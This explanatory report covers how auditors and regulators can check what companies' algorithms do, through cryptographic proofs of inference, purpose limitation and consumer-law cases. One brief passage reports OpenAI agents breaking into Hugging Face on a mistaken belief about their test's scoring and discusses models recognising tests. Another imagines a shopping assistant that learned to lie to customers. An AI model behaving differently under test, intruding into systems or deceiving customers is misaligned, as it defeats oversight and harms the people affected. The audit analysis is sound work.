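*Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) distinguishes two ways a company could mislead an auditor. It could edit a model's weights by hand, or it could train many models and submit whichever looks best. Queries alone would not reveal the edits, but an auditor with the training data and code could find them. Selecting the best-looking model is harder to detect, because rerunning the code on the same data would reproduce exactly the model the company disclosed. To detect it, the auditor would need the company to register in advance how it will choose a model. These conclusions assume that fear of penalties keeps companies from outright fabrication.

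### Language models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's defeat device was code that someone had written, so researchers could find it in the software. A language model might learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it, in which case there would be no such code to find.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face acted on a mistaken belief about how their test was scored. The incident shows that a model's beliefs about how people are judging it can greatly change what it does, so good behaviour in an obvious test gives an auditor less reason to expect the same in normal use. The incident is poor evidence of how often a model would recognise a test that its auditors had disguised, because these agents had read a paper about their test.

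The company may also run a different model from the one it names. A service that resells access to an expensive model could save money by using a compressed version for some answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that such a service could recognise unusual test questions and send only those to the real model. Even a service that knew nothing about the test could make the substitution harder to detect by mixing answers from several models.

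*KBF* (2026) uses ordinary-looking questions at the limits of a model's knowledge, where its mistakes can be as consistent as its correct answers. An auditor asks the official service and the suspect one the same questions and compares the results. This is useful against a dishonest reseller, but it cannot help when the developer is under suspicion, because the developer also controls the official service.

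### Proving which model produced an answer

Cryptography can replace some of the trust that these comparisons require. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, describe how a bank could use one to show that its approved credit-risk model produced a particular score. The procedure has three steps:

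1. **Commit.** The bank computes a short fingerprint from the model's weights and gives it to the auditor. In practice, changing any weight changes the fingerprint, and adding a secret random number to the calculation stops anyone from finding simple weights by guesswork.
2. **Prove.** For an input x and an output y, the bank generates a proof that it knows weights w that match the fingerprint and satisfy C(x, w) = y. Here C is the model's calculation, written as a long series of additions and multiplications.
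3. **Check.** The auditor runs a short program on the fingerprint, x, y and the proof. The program accepts a false statement only with negligible probability, and the auditor never sees w.

The check can be much shorter than the calculation because the proof encodes every step as polynomials. Two different polynomials of limited degree can agree at only a few points, so comparing them at random points almost certainly exposes an error anywhere in the calculation.

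The hotel site that scores offers by r × commission − price could use the same procedure. It commits to r = 3 and ranks a $103 offer that pays $3 in commission above a $100 offer that pays $1. The scores are −94 and −97, but the site keeps them secret and proves only that the first is higher. The auditor learns that r is above 1.5, as she would have from the ranking alone. She also learns that the committed formula produced this ranking. If the site later uses another value of r, it cannot produce valid proofs for the same fingerprint.

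The computation a proof needs depends on the size of the model, the hardware and what the proof keeps secret. Scaramuzza and colleagues found that proofs for small models are already practical on a desktop computer. For language models, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured proofs for several sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an established system called zkLLM. *Sable* (2026) reports needing much less computation for a larger model, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they do not guarantee that the weights stay secret.

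| Model | Number of weights | Time to generate a proof | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small credit-risk network | 7,800 | 0.7 seconds | Scaramuzza and colleagues |
| MobileNet-v2, for images | 3.5 million | About 7.8 seconds | Scaramuzza and colleagues |
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 104 seconds for 16 tokens | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 526 seconds for 16 tokens | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
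| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | About 0.015 to 0.024 seconds per token | *Sable* |

These times come from different machines, so they are not directly comparable. *Sable* also describes FlashProve, a system that does provide zero knowledge and needs a similar amount of computation for each weight the model actually uses. Checking a proof is much quicker than producing one. zkLLM's proof for Llama-2-7B took 2.36 seconds to check and was only 183 kilobytes long.

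Methods that need less computation give up some certainty or secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes checking the values along one path through the network instead of the whole calculation. Committing to all the values took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took about 12, but the proof grew to 3.4 megabytes and revealed the weights on that path.

A company could also provide proofs for only a random sample of its answers. If it used the wrong model for 1% of its answers, an auditor who demanded proofs for 300 chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of these. The company must commit to its full record of answers before it learns which ones the auditor has chosen. Customers also need a way to confirm that the record contains the answers they received, because otherwise the company could fill it with answers from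 the right model that it never gave anyone.

Researchers are extending such proofs to training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. Generating a proof for a 512-token challenge took 15.7 to 130.6 seconds, and committing to the weights took another 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights. At that rate, the commitment for the largest model would take about half an hour. A proof that covered all of training could show that a company used the training objective it disclosed, but not that the finished model pursues that objective in new conditions.

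### From the proof to the running service

Scaramuzza and colleagues call the main weakness of this approach the "deployment integrity gap". The bank could commit to an approved model, produce valid proofs whenever the auditor asks, and use another model for its customers. Volkswagen used the same trick, and the mathematics of the proof does not prevent it.

Secure hardware can help customers check that the system in use is the one that was tested. Some chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. When the program starts, the chip computes the program's fingerprint and signs it with a key that only the chip holds, producing a signed statement called an attestation. Before sending any data, a customer's phone could check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the one the company gave the auditor.

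A customer who relies on a chip's attestation has to trust the chip's manufacturer, as Godinot and colleagues point out. The attestation must also cover the connection the customer uses, because a company could run the approved program on one server for inspectors and a different program on another server for customers. If only the auditor requests attestations, the company can still tell her apart from other users.

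With both safeguards in place, the auditor knows which code ran and that it gave this output for this input, but not whether the input was accurate. The proof for the hotel ranking would still be valid if a booking site's price was four hours old. Proof systems also round the model's numbers, so the version in the proof can differ slightly from the original. Scaramuzza and colleagues put the error at up to 0.1%, which could reverse the order of two offers with nearly equal scores.

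The proofs also don't establish the purpose of the code. The proof that r = 3 put the $103 offer on top would be the same whether the managers chose that weight to raise revenue or because they believed high commissions were a sign of good hotels. The site could also prove that r = 0 without revealing the rest of its formula, and this would be strong evidence against a direct reward for commission. But if the formula also included a learned prediction of bookings, that prediction could still favour the booking sites that pay the most, even though every proof would be valid.

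## Purpose limitation: comparing the declared purpose with the actual use

A company can prove exactly which code it runs and still use people's data in ways it never told them about. Article 5(1)(b) of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) addresses this through the principle of purpose limitation. The principle has two parts, as the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth explains in *Article 29 Working Party clarifies purpose limitation principle*. An organisation must process personal data for a specified, explicit and legitimate purpose, and any further processing must be compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data.

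Purpose limitation concerns why a company uses data. A regulator enforcing it often has a simpler factual task than the experts in the Trivago case, because the regulator doesn't have to work out what a system optimises for. If a company says it collects phone numbers only to secure accounts, one confirmed use of a number for advertising contradicts that claim.

### How specific a purpose has to be

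In April 2013 the Article 29 Working Party, a group of European data protection regulators, issued an opinion on purpose limitation (WSGR Data Advisor, *European regulators opine on purpose limitation principle*, 2013). The opinion interpreted the directive that the GDPR later replaced. In its press release, *European data protection authorities clarify principle of purpose limitation* (2013), the Working Party based the principle on the value of honouring people's expectations, since someone who gives personal data to a company usually expects the company to use the data for certain purposes.

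Many privacy policies gave people little idea what to expect. According to Hunton's *Purpose limitation clarity at last*, the opinion criticised "improving user's experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" as too broad. An explicit purpose must leave no doubt about what the company means.

A vague promise makes it harder to prove that a company misled people. Under purpose limitation, however, the vagueness is itself a ground for complaint, and the regulator can establish it by reading the privacy policy. If the company then states its purpose more precisely, that statement can be tested against evidence.

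### Personalised content and viewing time

Suppose a video service tells users that it collects their viewing histories to "personalise content", then uses the histories to train a model that picks videos to maximise viewing time. Whether this breaches purpose limitation depends on how one reads the declared purpose.

The company would argue that its purpose has not changed. Any system that personalises content has to maximise something, and the company uses viewing time to measure whether the system chose well. Users expected the system to select videos based on their histories, and it did. If every change to a training objective counted as a new purpose, the company would have to send notices whenever its engineers adjusted a formula, and few people would read them.

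A critic would reply that maximising viewing time is a further purpose. Someone who reads "personalise content" probably expects videos that suit her, while longer viewing allows the company to sell more advertising. The two aims often, but not always, lead to the same choices. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranked feed showed people political tweets they would rather not have seen. If the video service kept changes that its own trials showed had raised viewing time and lowered satisfaction, it could hardly claim to use the histories only to give people what suited them. It would then have to argue that the further use was compatible with the original purpose.

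The declared purpose may also have been too vague from the start. "Personalise content" applies equally to a feed that follows users' wishes and to one that keeps them watching against their wishes, so users can't tell which to expect. The phrase is close to "improving user's experience", one of the four labels that the Working Party criticised.

The argument that the declared purpose is too vague seems the strongest, and it needs the least evidence. A regulator would need only the privacy policy and one document that states the training objective. The company is right, though, that many changes to an objective have nothing to do with purpose. If its engineers replaced one measure of prediction error with another, users would have no reason to care. The company could address the vagueness without revealing a formula by telling people that it uses their histories "to choose videos that will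 keep you watching for longer".

A company might also defend training as a statistical use of data. PANELFIT's *Purpose limitation*, a set of guidelines that covers AI projects, says that reusing data for a new scientific, historical or statistical purpose should be lawful if the organisation takes appropriate measures, particularly data minimisation. This defence would be weak for a model that decides what each viewer sees next.

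The same dispute could arise if a supermarket collected purchase records to award loyalty points and then used them to train a pricing model. Customers would have even less reason to expect this than viewers have to expect a feed that maximises viewing time. Funta and Kohlenz, in *Purpose limitation and machine learning*, consider the difficulties particularly pronounced in sales, where companies hold transaction histories and loyalty programme data.

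### When the data have become a model

Purpose limitation applies to personal data, and a trained model may not count as personal data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models*, argue that trained models often consist of anonymous data, even if the training data were personal. A company that could not lawfully reuse the original records for a new purpose might therefore be free to reuse a model trained on them.

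*Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2024) gives the example of patients who agree to the use of their medical data in clinical research. Someone could later use the anonymised data, or a model trained on them, to score insurance risks or screen job applicants. The people harmed may not be the patients. According to heise online's *Philosopher*, Mühlhoff points out that the predictions also affect third parties who never gave any data or consented to anything.

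Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to extend purpose limitation to models. In an abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Updating purpose limitation for AI*, they propose that whoever trains a model must define its intended purpose and restrict its use to that purpose. A talk of the same title, announced by the University of Oxford, describes a "dual framework" that would cover both training datasets and trained models.

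The proposal addresses a gap, since the insurer in the example could do as much harm with the model as with the records. But a developer could define a model's purpose as loosely as companies now define purposes for data. A language model also has no single purpose, so a rule would forbid most of its uses or allow nearly all of them, depending on how strict it was.

A strict rule could also block reuse that almost everybody would welcome. For example, a research institute might want to take a model that a hospital trained to find tumours in its patients' scans and adapt it for a different disease. A regulator could allow exceptions, but it would then have to decide which new purposes were close enough to the original, much as it does now for data.

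Purpose limitation would be harder to enforce for models than for data. An investigator can follow one phone number through a company's systems, but she could rarely tell from an insurer's scores that its model came from a hospital. She would need the insurer's records of the model's origin. A cryptographic commitment to the hospital's model could help if the insurer used the model unchanged, but further training would change the weights, so they would no longer match the commitment.

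### Following a phone number into advertising

Many websites offer two-factor authentication, in which a person logs in with a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to their phone. In early 2018, Venkatadri, Lucherini and colleagues, in *Investigating sources of PII used in Facebook's targeted advertising*, tested whether Facebook also used the phone numbers people gave for this to target advertisements. (PII stands for personally identifying information.)

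Facebook let advertisers upload lists of phone numbers or email addresses and show ads to the users who matched. The researchers bought new SIM cards and kept only the numbers that advertisers could not yet use to reach anyone. They gave each number to Facebook in only one way and checked over the following weeks whether advertisers could use it.

To check a number, they relied on Facebook's estimate of how many active users matched an uploaded list. If the count rose when they added the number, the number belonged to somebody. But Facebook blurred the count. It rounded the true figure in steps of two, added or subtracted a random amount drawn from 20 consecutive values, and rounded the result in steps of ten. The researchers got around this in three steps:

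1. They found a list for which one more match would raise the first rounded figure by two.
2. They padded the list with invented records that matched nobody. The true count stayed the same, but Facebook's random amount depended on the records in the list, so each new set of padding produced a new estimate. They collected 1,225.
3. They added the test number and did the same again. If the number matched an active user, the range of 20 values moved up by two, so the lowest estimate should have appeared in 10% fewer of the samples, or about 123. They counted a fall of more than 90 as a match.

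In earlier trials, a list without a new match had never varied by more than 60, so the threshold of 90 left some room for error. The method also correctly recognised five phone numbers and email addresses that Facebook already had for the researchers, and matched none of the invented ones.

| How Facebook received the contact details | When advertisers could use them |
|---|---|
| The user added them to a profile and verified them | Within 6 days |
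| The user gave a number to Facebook Messenger | After 9 days |
| The user asked for alerts about unfamiliar logins | After 17 days |
| The user set up two-factor authentication | After 22 days |
| A friend uploaded a phone's contact list | Within 36 days |
| The user gave a number to WhatsApp | Not within a month |
| An advertiser uploaded a customer list | Not within a month |

The researchers then paid for advertisements aimed at the numbers that had become usable. The advertisements for the numbers from two-factor authentication, login alerts and the friend's contact list reached the right accounts, which ruled out a match with someone else. No advertisement arrived for the profile or Messenger numbers, although the researchers had bid four times the default price. If they had relied on advertisements alone, they would have missed these two of the five sources.

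### What the test proved

The result for two-factor authentication came from one phone number on one account. It showed that Facebook could use a security number for advertising, and did so even with the account's privacy controls at their strictest, but not how many people this affected, when it began or who had decided on it. The method also covered only advertisements aimed at people through their contact details, so the researchers could have missed uses of the numbers in other kinds of advertising.

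The negative results are weaker evidence. If Facebook used a random 30% of WhatsApp numbers for advertising, a test with one number would miss this 70% of the time, and the researchers would need nine numbers for a 95% chance of finding at least one in use. Venkatadri and colleagues say that Facebook may have used WhatsApp numbers in situations they did not consider.

Outsiders could see some of what Facebook had told users. On its website, Facebook told people adding a phone number for security that the number would help them reset their password, "find friends, get SMS updates and more". The words "and more" linked to a general data policy that allowed Facebook to use people's information to personalise advertisements. The mobile app did not mention other uses. "And more" hardly specifies a purpose, although Facebook could say that it had disclosed the advertising use to anyone who followed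 the link.

The Jakarta Post's *Facebook admits phone numbers may be used to target ads* (2018) reports that Facebook responded to the study by saying it used the information people provided to offer them something better. That defence resembles the labels the Working Party had criticised five years earlier.

Nobody could repeat the test unchanged a year later, because Facebook had stopped showing the estimates for uploaded lists after the researchers discovered that they could leak information about users. Advertisers could still see a different estimate that might have worked instead, but an outside test of this kind works only while the company publishes some figure that depends on the hidden use.

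### The cases against Facebook and Twitter

In July 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion to settle a privacy case. Most of the case concerned violations of a 2012 order, for example through sharing data with the developers of outside apps. The allegation about phone numbers was separate, Count 6 in the US Department of Justice's (2019) summary, so we can infer little from the size of the penalty about how seriously the FTC took that allegation. The complaint, as quoted in World Privacy Forum's *Highlights of the FTC and DOJ Facebook complaint and order*, covered requests for security information between November 2015 and March 2018.

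The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook deceived users by telling them that it collected their phone numbers for a security feature without disclosing that it also used them for advertising. A European regulator applying purpose limitation would need much the same facts, but the legal test is different. Deception depends on what Facebook told people, so a clear notice on the screen might have defeated the allegation. Under purpose limitation, a clear notice would still leave open whether the purpose was legitimate, and a notice given after collection would not settle whether the new use was compatible with the old one.

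In October 2019, Twitter told users that it might have used their security details for advertising and that it had stopped that September, according to a later notice that PogoWasRight reproduces. In May 2022, the FTC alleged that more than 140 million people had given Twitter phone numbers or email addresses for security between 2014 and 2019 without learning that Twitter would also use them for advertising. Twitter settled for $150 million. An outside test with new SIM cards could have detected the practice, but only Twitter's records could show how many people had provided their details for security.

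Twitter also said it had never shared phone numbers or email addresses with advertisers. That is consistent with the FTC's account, in which Twitter matched its users' details against lists that advertisers supplied. An investigator who looked only for data leaving the company would have found nothing wrong.

Two FTC commissioners, Wilson and Phillips (2022), relied on what people reasonably expect when they hand over information for a specific security purpose. The Working Party had also started from people's expectations. On that basis, it is hard to see how a European company could defend advertising as compatible with account security. People give a phone number to keep strangers out of their accounts, and using it for advertising doesn't help with that. The FTC also alleged that Twitter had broken the privacy principles it had to follow to receive personal data from the European Union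 and Switzerland.

Both companies settled, so no court tested the evidence at a trial. The orders still bar Facebook from using phone numbers for advertising if it obtained them for a security feature, and bar Twitter from profiting from the data it collected deceptively.

### What a company has to show

The researchers had to prove what Facebook was doing, but the GDPR's accountability principle, in Article 5(2), requires the controller (the organisation responsible for the processing) to show that it follows the rules. If nobody could tell whether a company had used phone numbers collected for security for advertising as well, the company would have failed to meet this duty, even though an outside critic could not prove misuse.

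PANELFIT's checklist asks whether an organisation has identified its purposes clearly and documented them. A document of that kind mostly restates what the company has declared. To show actual use, the company would also need a record of where each kind of data goes. For the invented video service and for a site that collects security numbers, it might contain entries like these:

| Data | Declared purpose | Systems that read them | What those systems do |
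|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number for two-factor authentication | Account security | Login service, advertising service | Send login codes, match users to advertisers' lists |
| Viewing history | Personalise content | Recommendation model | Choose videos to maximise viewing time |

A regulator could find the problem with the phone number from the third column alone, because an advertising service has no reason to read a security number. The third column looks harmless for the viewing history, and only the last column shows that the model maximises viewing time. A record of data flows is therefore good evidence of some breaches of purpose limitation but poor evidence of others. The company could also leave a system out of the record, so the regulator would want to compare the record with automatic logs of which programs read the data.

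The FTC's order against Facebook similarly requires the company to review the privacy effects of every new or changed product before introducing it, and to document its decisions. Every two years, an independent assessor must evaluate the privacy programme through the assessor's own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, without relying primarily on what Facebook's managers assert. The assessor could, for instance, repeat the test with new phone numbers and then investigate inside the company why a number had become usable.

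### What one person can find out

A person who suspects that a company has misdescribed its system can ask for an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered how much a company has to reveal in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

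The case began when a mobile phone operator refused to give a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as a poor credit risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency sent her a score that suggested very good credit, and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The Vienna court deciding what the agency still had to disclose to her saw clear signs that this information was untrue.

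The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the agency's stated method and its real assessment gave different results, the agency had to explain the real assessment. A company therefore can't meet this duty by describing how it meant the system to work.

She must also be able to understand the explanation. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court of Justice suggested that the Vienna court might accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This resembles what Parkes did when he varied the inputs to Trivago's algorithm, but it would cover only one person's case.

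Such an explanation can be accurate without identifying the objective. Suppose one lender approves a €1,000 loan whenever it estimates the chance of repayment at above 90%. A second lender gains €100 if the customer repays, loses €900 if she doesn't, and approves whenever it expects a profit. Its expected profit is positive only when the chance of repayment is above 90%, so the two lenders approve the same people. Both could truthfully tell a rejected customer that she would have got the loan with €200 more income a month. If the gain on a repaid loan rose to €200, the second lender would approve anyone with a chance of repayment above about 82%, while the first would still require more than 90%. An authority with access to the lending rule could run this test, but a customer can't.

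The right is also narrow, because the ruling concerns decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The GDPR's examples are the refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. The order of hotels on a comparison site or videos in a feed would rarely qualify.

### Trade secrets and other people's data

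Dun & Bradstreet argued that it could withhold further information to protect a trade secret. Austrian law supported this position, because it normally ruled out access that would endanger a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not permit such a general exclusion. A company that considers information protected must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

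CK might therefore never see the formula, but authorities can demand that the agency hand over any information they need for their tasks, and the GDPR binds their staff to professional secrecy. This works only if the authority has people who can check a formula against real decisions.

That check may need other people's data. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the agency to supply the formula, the values it had assigned to CK, and a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Without a comparison like this, the agency could produce a formula that explained her score but that it had never used for anyone else. The Court of Justice treated other people's personal data like trade secrets, so the agency would give the list to the authority or the court, not directly to her.

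### Keeping enough data to check

Data protection law limits how much personal data a company may keep and for how long, but an audit often needs data that a company would otherwise delete. The agency scored CK before the Austrian judgment of October 2019, which found the agency in breach, and the Court of Justice did not rule until February 2025. Anyone checking her score after that ruling would need records more than five years old. A company that kept logs only for the AI Act's six-month minimum would have deleted them long before.

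Outside tests use personal data too. To work out how Facebook blurred its estimates, Venkatadri and colleagues collected 103 phone numbers and email addresses of friends and relatives. They chose people who had already given Facebook these details, so the company learned nothing new about them from the test.

A company could keep less data without making audits impossible. Suppose a lender makes a million automated decisions a year, keeps complete records of a random 10,000, and deletes the rest much sooner. An auditor could still estimate the share of applicants it rejected, or the share whose result would change under a different rule, to within about one percentage point. But if a customer in CK's position challenged her result three years later, there would be a 99% chance that her record was gone. A company that wants to answer such challenges has to keep some record of every decision,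 at least until the time for a challenge has passed.

The records a company needs to keep depend on what it may later have to prove. To show that no advertising system ever read a security number, it needs a log of which programs read that kind of data and when, but the log need not contain the numbers. To show why it refused someone credit, it has to keep the applicant's data as they stood on the day of the decision, along with the version of the formula it used. It could replace the applicant's name with a code and store the key separately, but the record would still be about that person.

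The audit log also needs its own declared purpose. A video service that kept viewing histories for inspectors and then trained its recommendation model on them would be doing what Facebook did when it used phone numbers collected for account security to target ads. A regulator should therefore ask which programs can read the log, as well as what it contains.

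## Effect-based rules: judging what the system does to people

Under effect-based rules, most of which are in consumer law, an authority has to show what a practice does to people, or is likely to do, and usually does not have to prove the company's reasons for it. Purpose limitation differs because a company that uses phone numbers collected for security for advertising breaches it even if no user is worse off.

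### What an authority has to prove

| Rule | Elements | Where intent matters |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (EU), general test | The practice falls short of professional diligence, and it materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour or is likely to | Not needed for a breach |
| Section 5 of the FTC Act (US), unfairness | The practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid it, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it | Not needed for a breach, but knowledge is needed for some penalties |
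| Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act (EU) | An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | One of two routes to proving distortion, and part of the description of some techniques |

Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) summarises the European Commission's proposal to carry the directive's general test over into a new law. Professional diligence is the skill and care that people may reasonably expect of a trader, given honest market practice or good faith in its field. A practice materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. Such decisions include buying something and, under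 the Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive, continuing to scroll through a feed.

For misleading practices, the authority does not have to prove a lack of diligence. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency had advertised that certain hotels could be booked only through it. The hotels had agreed to this in their contracts but broke the agreement without the agency's knowledge. The Court of Justice held that if the advertising was misleading, it was a breach even if the agency had been careful.

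The FTC used the American ban on deception against Facebook and Twitter over security phone numbers, but a separate ban on unfairness covers practices that deceive nobody. According to the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a small harm to a large number of people can be a substantial injury, but emotional effects ordinarily are not enough. A site that overcharges a million people by a dollar each is therefore easier to challenge than a feed that makes a million people angry. The feed's operator could also argue that users can avoid the injury by closing the app, and the FTC would then need evidence that many of them struggle to do so. To obtain civil penalties for breaking one of its trade rules, the FTC has to show that the company knew, or should be taken to have known, that the rule prohibited the practice.

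Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, refers to "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour. "Objective" here means the aim of distorting behaviour, not the quantity a system maximises. A feed trained to maximise viewing time does not have the objective of impairing anyone's judgement, even if it increases viewing time by doing so. An authority that proved the training objective would still have to prove either the aim or the effect of distortion.

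The word "purposefully" causes another difficulty. Suppose a shopping assistant learned during training that it sold more when it falsely told customers that their friends had bought the same thing, and nobody at the company planned this. Under the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended significant harm, and the authority could call the technique deceptive. The company could reply that "purposefully" applies to deceptive techniques as well as manipulative ones, and that nobody meant to deceive customers.

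### Why Trivago's liability did not need a settled objective

The Australian Consumer Law prohibits conduct that misleads people or is likely to mislead them, whatever the company intended. Applied to Trivago's top offers, the test has three steps:

1. **What Trivago conveyed.** Its advertisements and the layout of its site told travellers that the top offer was the cheapest, or had some other feature that made it more attractive.
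2. **Whether that was true.** Often it was not, as Trivago's own data and algorithm showed.
3. **Whether travellers were likely to believe it.** The offer stood out in large green type on a site that promised the best price.

None of these steps requires knowing how much weight the ranking gave to fees. Trivago's message to travellers would have been false whether it was maximising revenue, balancing revenue against low prices, or sincerely using high bids as a proxy for quality.

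Another part of the case did not depend on the ranking algorithm. Trivago showed some offers beside a higher, crossed-out price, which suggested a saving. This comparison was misleading because the higher price was sometimes for a more luxurious room at the same hotel.

The same facts could lead to different results under the other tests. In the European Union, an authority would also have to show that the practice was likely to affect a transactional decision, which is easy when people book the more expensive room. In the United States, travellers' losses of about A$30 million would probably count as substantial, but Trivago could argue that anyone could have avoided them by clicking on "More Deals". A case under the AI Act would be the hardest to make, because the Act requires significant harm.

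European law now has a more direct rule for such sites. Since 28 May 2022, the consolidated *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)* has prohibited search results that do not clearly disclose payments made specifically for a higher ranking. To apply this to a site like Trivago, an authority would need the contracts and bidding rules. If booking sites were paying for position, it would not have to measure how much the fee affected the ranking.

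### The findings against TikTok and Meta

It is harder to identify a promise that a video feed's effects could break. The European Commission has instead pursued TikTok and Meta under the Digital Services Act's duty to assess and reduce risks. It therefore has to prove that the company assessed the risk badly or did too little about it, but does not have to prove that a feature harmed anyone.

The Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (6 February 2026). *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (10 July 2026) covers the same four features. Report's *TikTok's algorithms deemed dangerous to mental health of EU users* (2026) describes further findings from 6 November about "rabbit holes", in which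 TikTok repeatedly recommends similar videos about subjects such as sadness or weight loss.

| Findings | What the company allegedly failed to consider properly | Changes the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, February | How long minors use the app at night, and how often people open it | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks, adapt the recommendations |
| Meta, July | Minors' use at night, and how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive use | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, make recommendations less engagement-driven |
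| TikTok, November | How recommendations may lead people into rabbit holes | Rely more on stated preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, improve user controls, test the algorithm regularly |

The Commission based its February findings on TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, and answers to requests for information, as well as scientific research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. Capital's *Comisia Europeană*, a Romanian report, gives the fullest account of Meta's alleged failings: users could easily dismiss its time-management tools, even those switched on by default for teenagers, and parental controls worked only for parents with enough time and technical skill.

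These are sensible things to examine, but the February announcement contains no estimate of how much any feature increases use. Night-time use alone doesn't show that the app keeps teenagers awake, because a teenager may open it when she cannot sleep. The claim about weak tools is easier to check from logs. A reminder to stop did not work if 95% of users dismissed it and then watched for as long as similar users who had received no reminder.

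TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge "categorically false" DSA addictive design findings*). In its defence, it said that experts do not agree on a single way to regulate screen time (Euronews, 2026, *TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law, Commission says*). It pointed to its time limits, its prompts to close the app at night and its badges for people who stick to their limits. These tools exist, but the Commission's complaint was that they do not work, and TikTok could answer that only with figures on their effects. TikTok also rejected the November findings, saying the Commission had distorted how the platform is built (Cybernews, *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*).

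Erkul Dayanç (2026) explains in *EU says Meta's 'addictive' Facebook, Instagram design may breach Digital Services Act* that Meta could examine the Commission's evidence and reply in writing before any decision. The Commission's November findings against TikTok were all preliminary when issued. IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover if the Commission confirms its view.

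The legal basis is also open to dispute. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls it "contestable" in Meta's case and describes the announcement as largely strategic and symbolic. Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, notes that "addictive design" still has no precise definition. She argues that it is best understood as a property of a whole service, whose features, user data and algorithms together maximise engagement. This view fits how feeds work, but it makes the cause of any harm harder to isolate. If autoplay is harmful only when combined with very good recommendations, a test of autoplay on a service with poor recommendations would find no harm.

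In its November findings, the Commission also says that TikTok's ranking gives viewing time priority over people's requests to see less of something, so pressing "not interested" may not change the feed enough. An auditor could test the button's effect from outside by comparing matched accounts that watch the same videos but differ in whether they press it. She would need TikTok's own scores to find out how much weight viewing time has.

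### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, five days after those findings, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, keep the directive's tests, and add a chapter of specific duties. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the proposal and the EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

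Article 5(4)(c) would make any breach of the new duties an unfair practice in itself. According to National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act*, an authority would no longer have to show that the practice was likely to distort the average consumer's decision. How much work this would save the authority depends on the duty.

| Proposed duty | What the authority would prove | What it could leave out |
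|---|---|---|
| Article 17: let adults switch off certain features | The product is designed to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or foreseeably does, and users cannot switch off a listed feature | That the feature changed anyone's decision |
| Article 26(4)(b): disclose a shopping agent's conflicts of interest | The agent's provider received a payment for proposing a contract, or had another conflict, and did not disclose it and obtain confirmation | That the payment affected the proposal |
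| Article 10: no deceptive or manipulative interfaces | The interface is likely to deceive, manipulate or otherwise materially distort behaviour | Likely effects, but only for patterns on a blacklist |
| Article 13: no harmful personalised prices for minors or vulnerable people | Profiling set the price, harm was reasonably likely, and the trader knew with reasonable certainty whom it was charging | That the price changed a purchase |

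Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) lists the features that Article 17 covers:

- autoplay and other uninterrupted consumption without regular stopping points;
- notifications unrelated to the user's own activity;
- rewards for using a service at set times or more often;
- features that simulate a personal relationship.

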